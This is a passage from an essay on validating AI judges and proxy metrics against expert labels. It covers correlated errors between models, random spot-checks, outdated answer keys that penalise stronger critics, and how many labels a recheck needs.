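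Changing the supplier or type of judge may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models' errors were still correlated with those of a separate grading model after each supplier's more capable version replaced the original.

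A model can provide many of the labels if experts check a random sample of them, including cases where the model and the proxy agree. Checking only disagreements would save time but would miss every mistake the model and the proxy share.

### A new test for each generation

As critics improve, labels from an older model can start to give better critics lower scores. Dorner and colleagues show this for questions with two possible answers. Suppose the answer key comes from an old model that is right on 80 of 100 such questions. A new model that is right on those 80 and 10 more agrees with the key on 90 questions, including the 10 that both models get wrong. A perfect model agrees with the key on only 80, so it scores lower.

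A proxy that matched expert labels for one generation of critics may not match them for the next, or after a change in the judge or the model writing the proofs. Manyara and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a surrogate that works for one disease or drug may fail for another.

Using the proxy can also hide a decline in its validity. If a team accepts critiques that score well and sends only doubtful ones to experts, it stops collecting expert labels in the range where it trusts the proxy most. Schultzberg's remedy is to send a random share of the confident decisions for checking as well.

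Checking a proxy on a new generation of models can take fewer expert labels than the original study if the check only needs to catch a large drop in agreement. If the proxy used to agree with experts on 80% of hard cases, 36 new labels give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. Detecting a fall to 70% with the same probability takes 137 labels. The labels have to come from hard cases in the new models' work.
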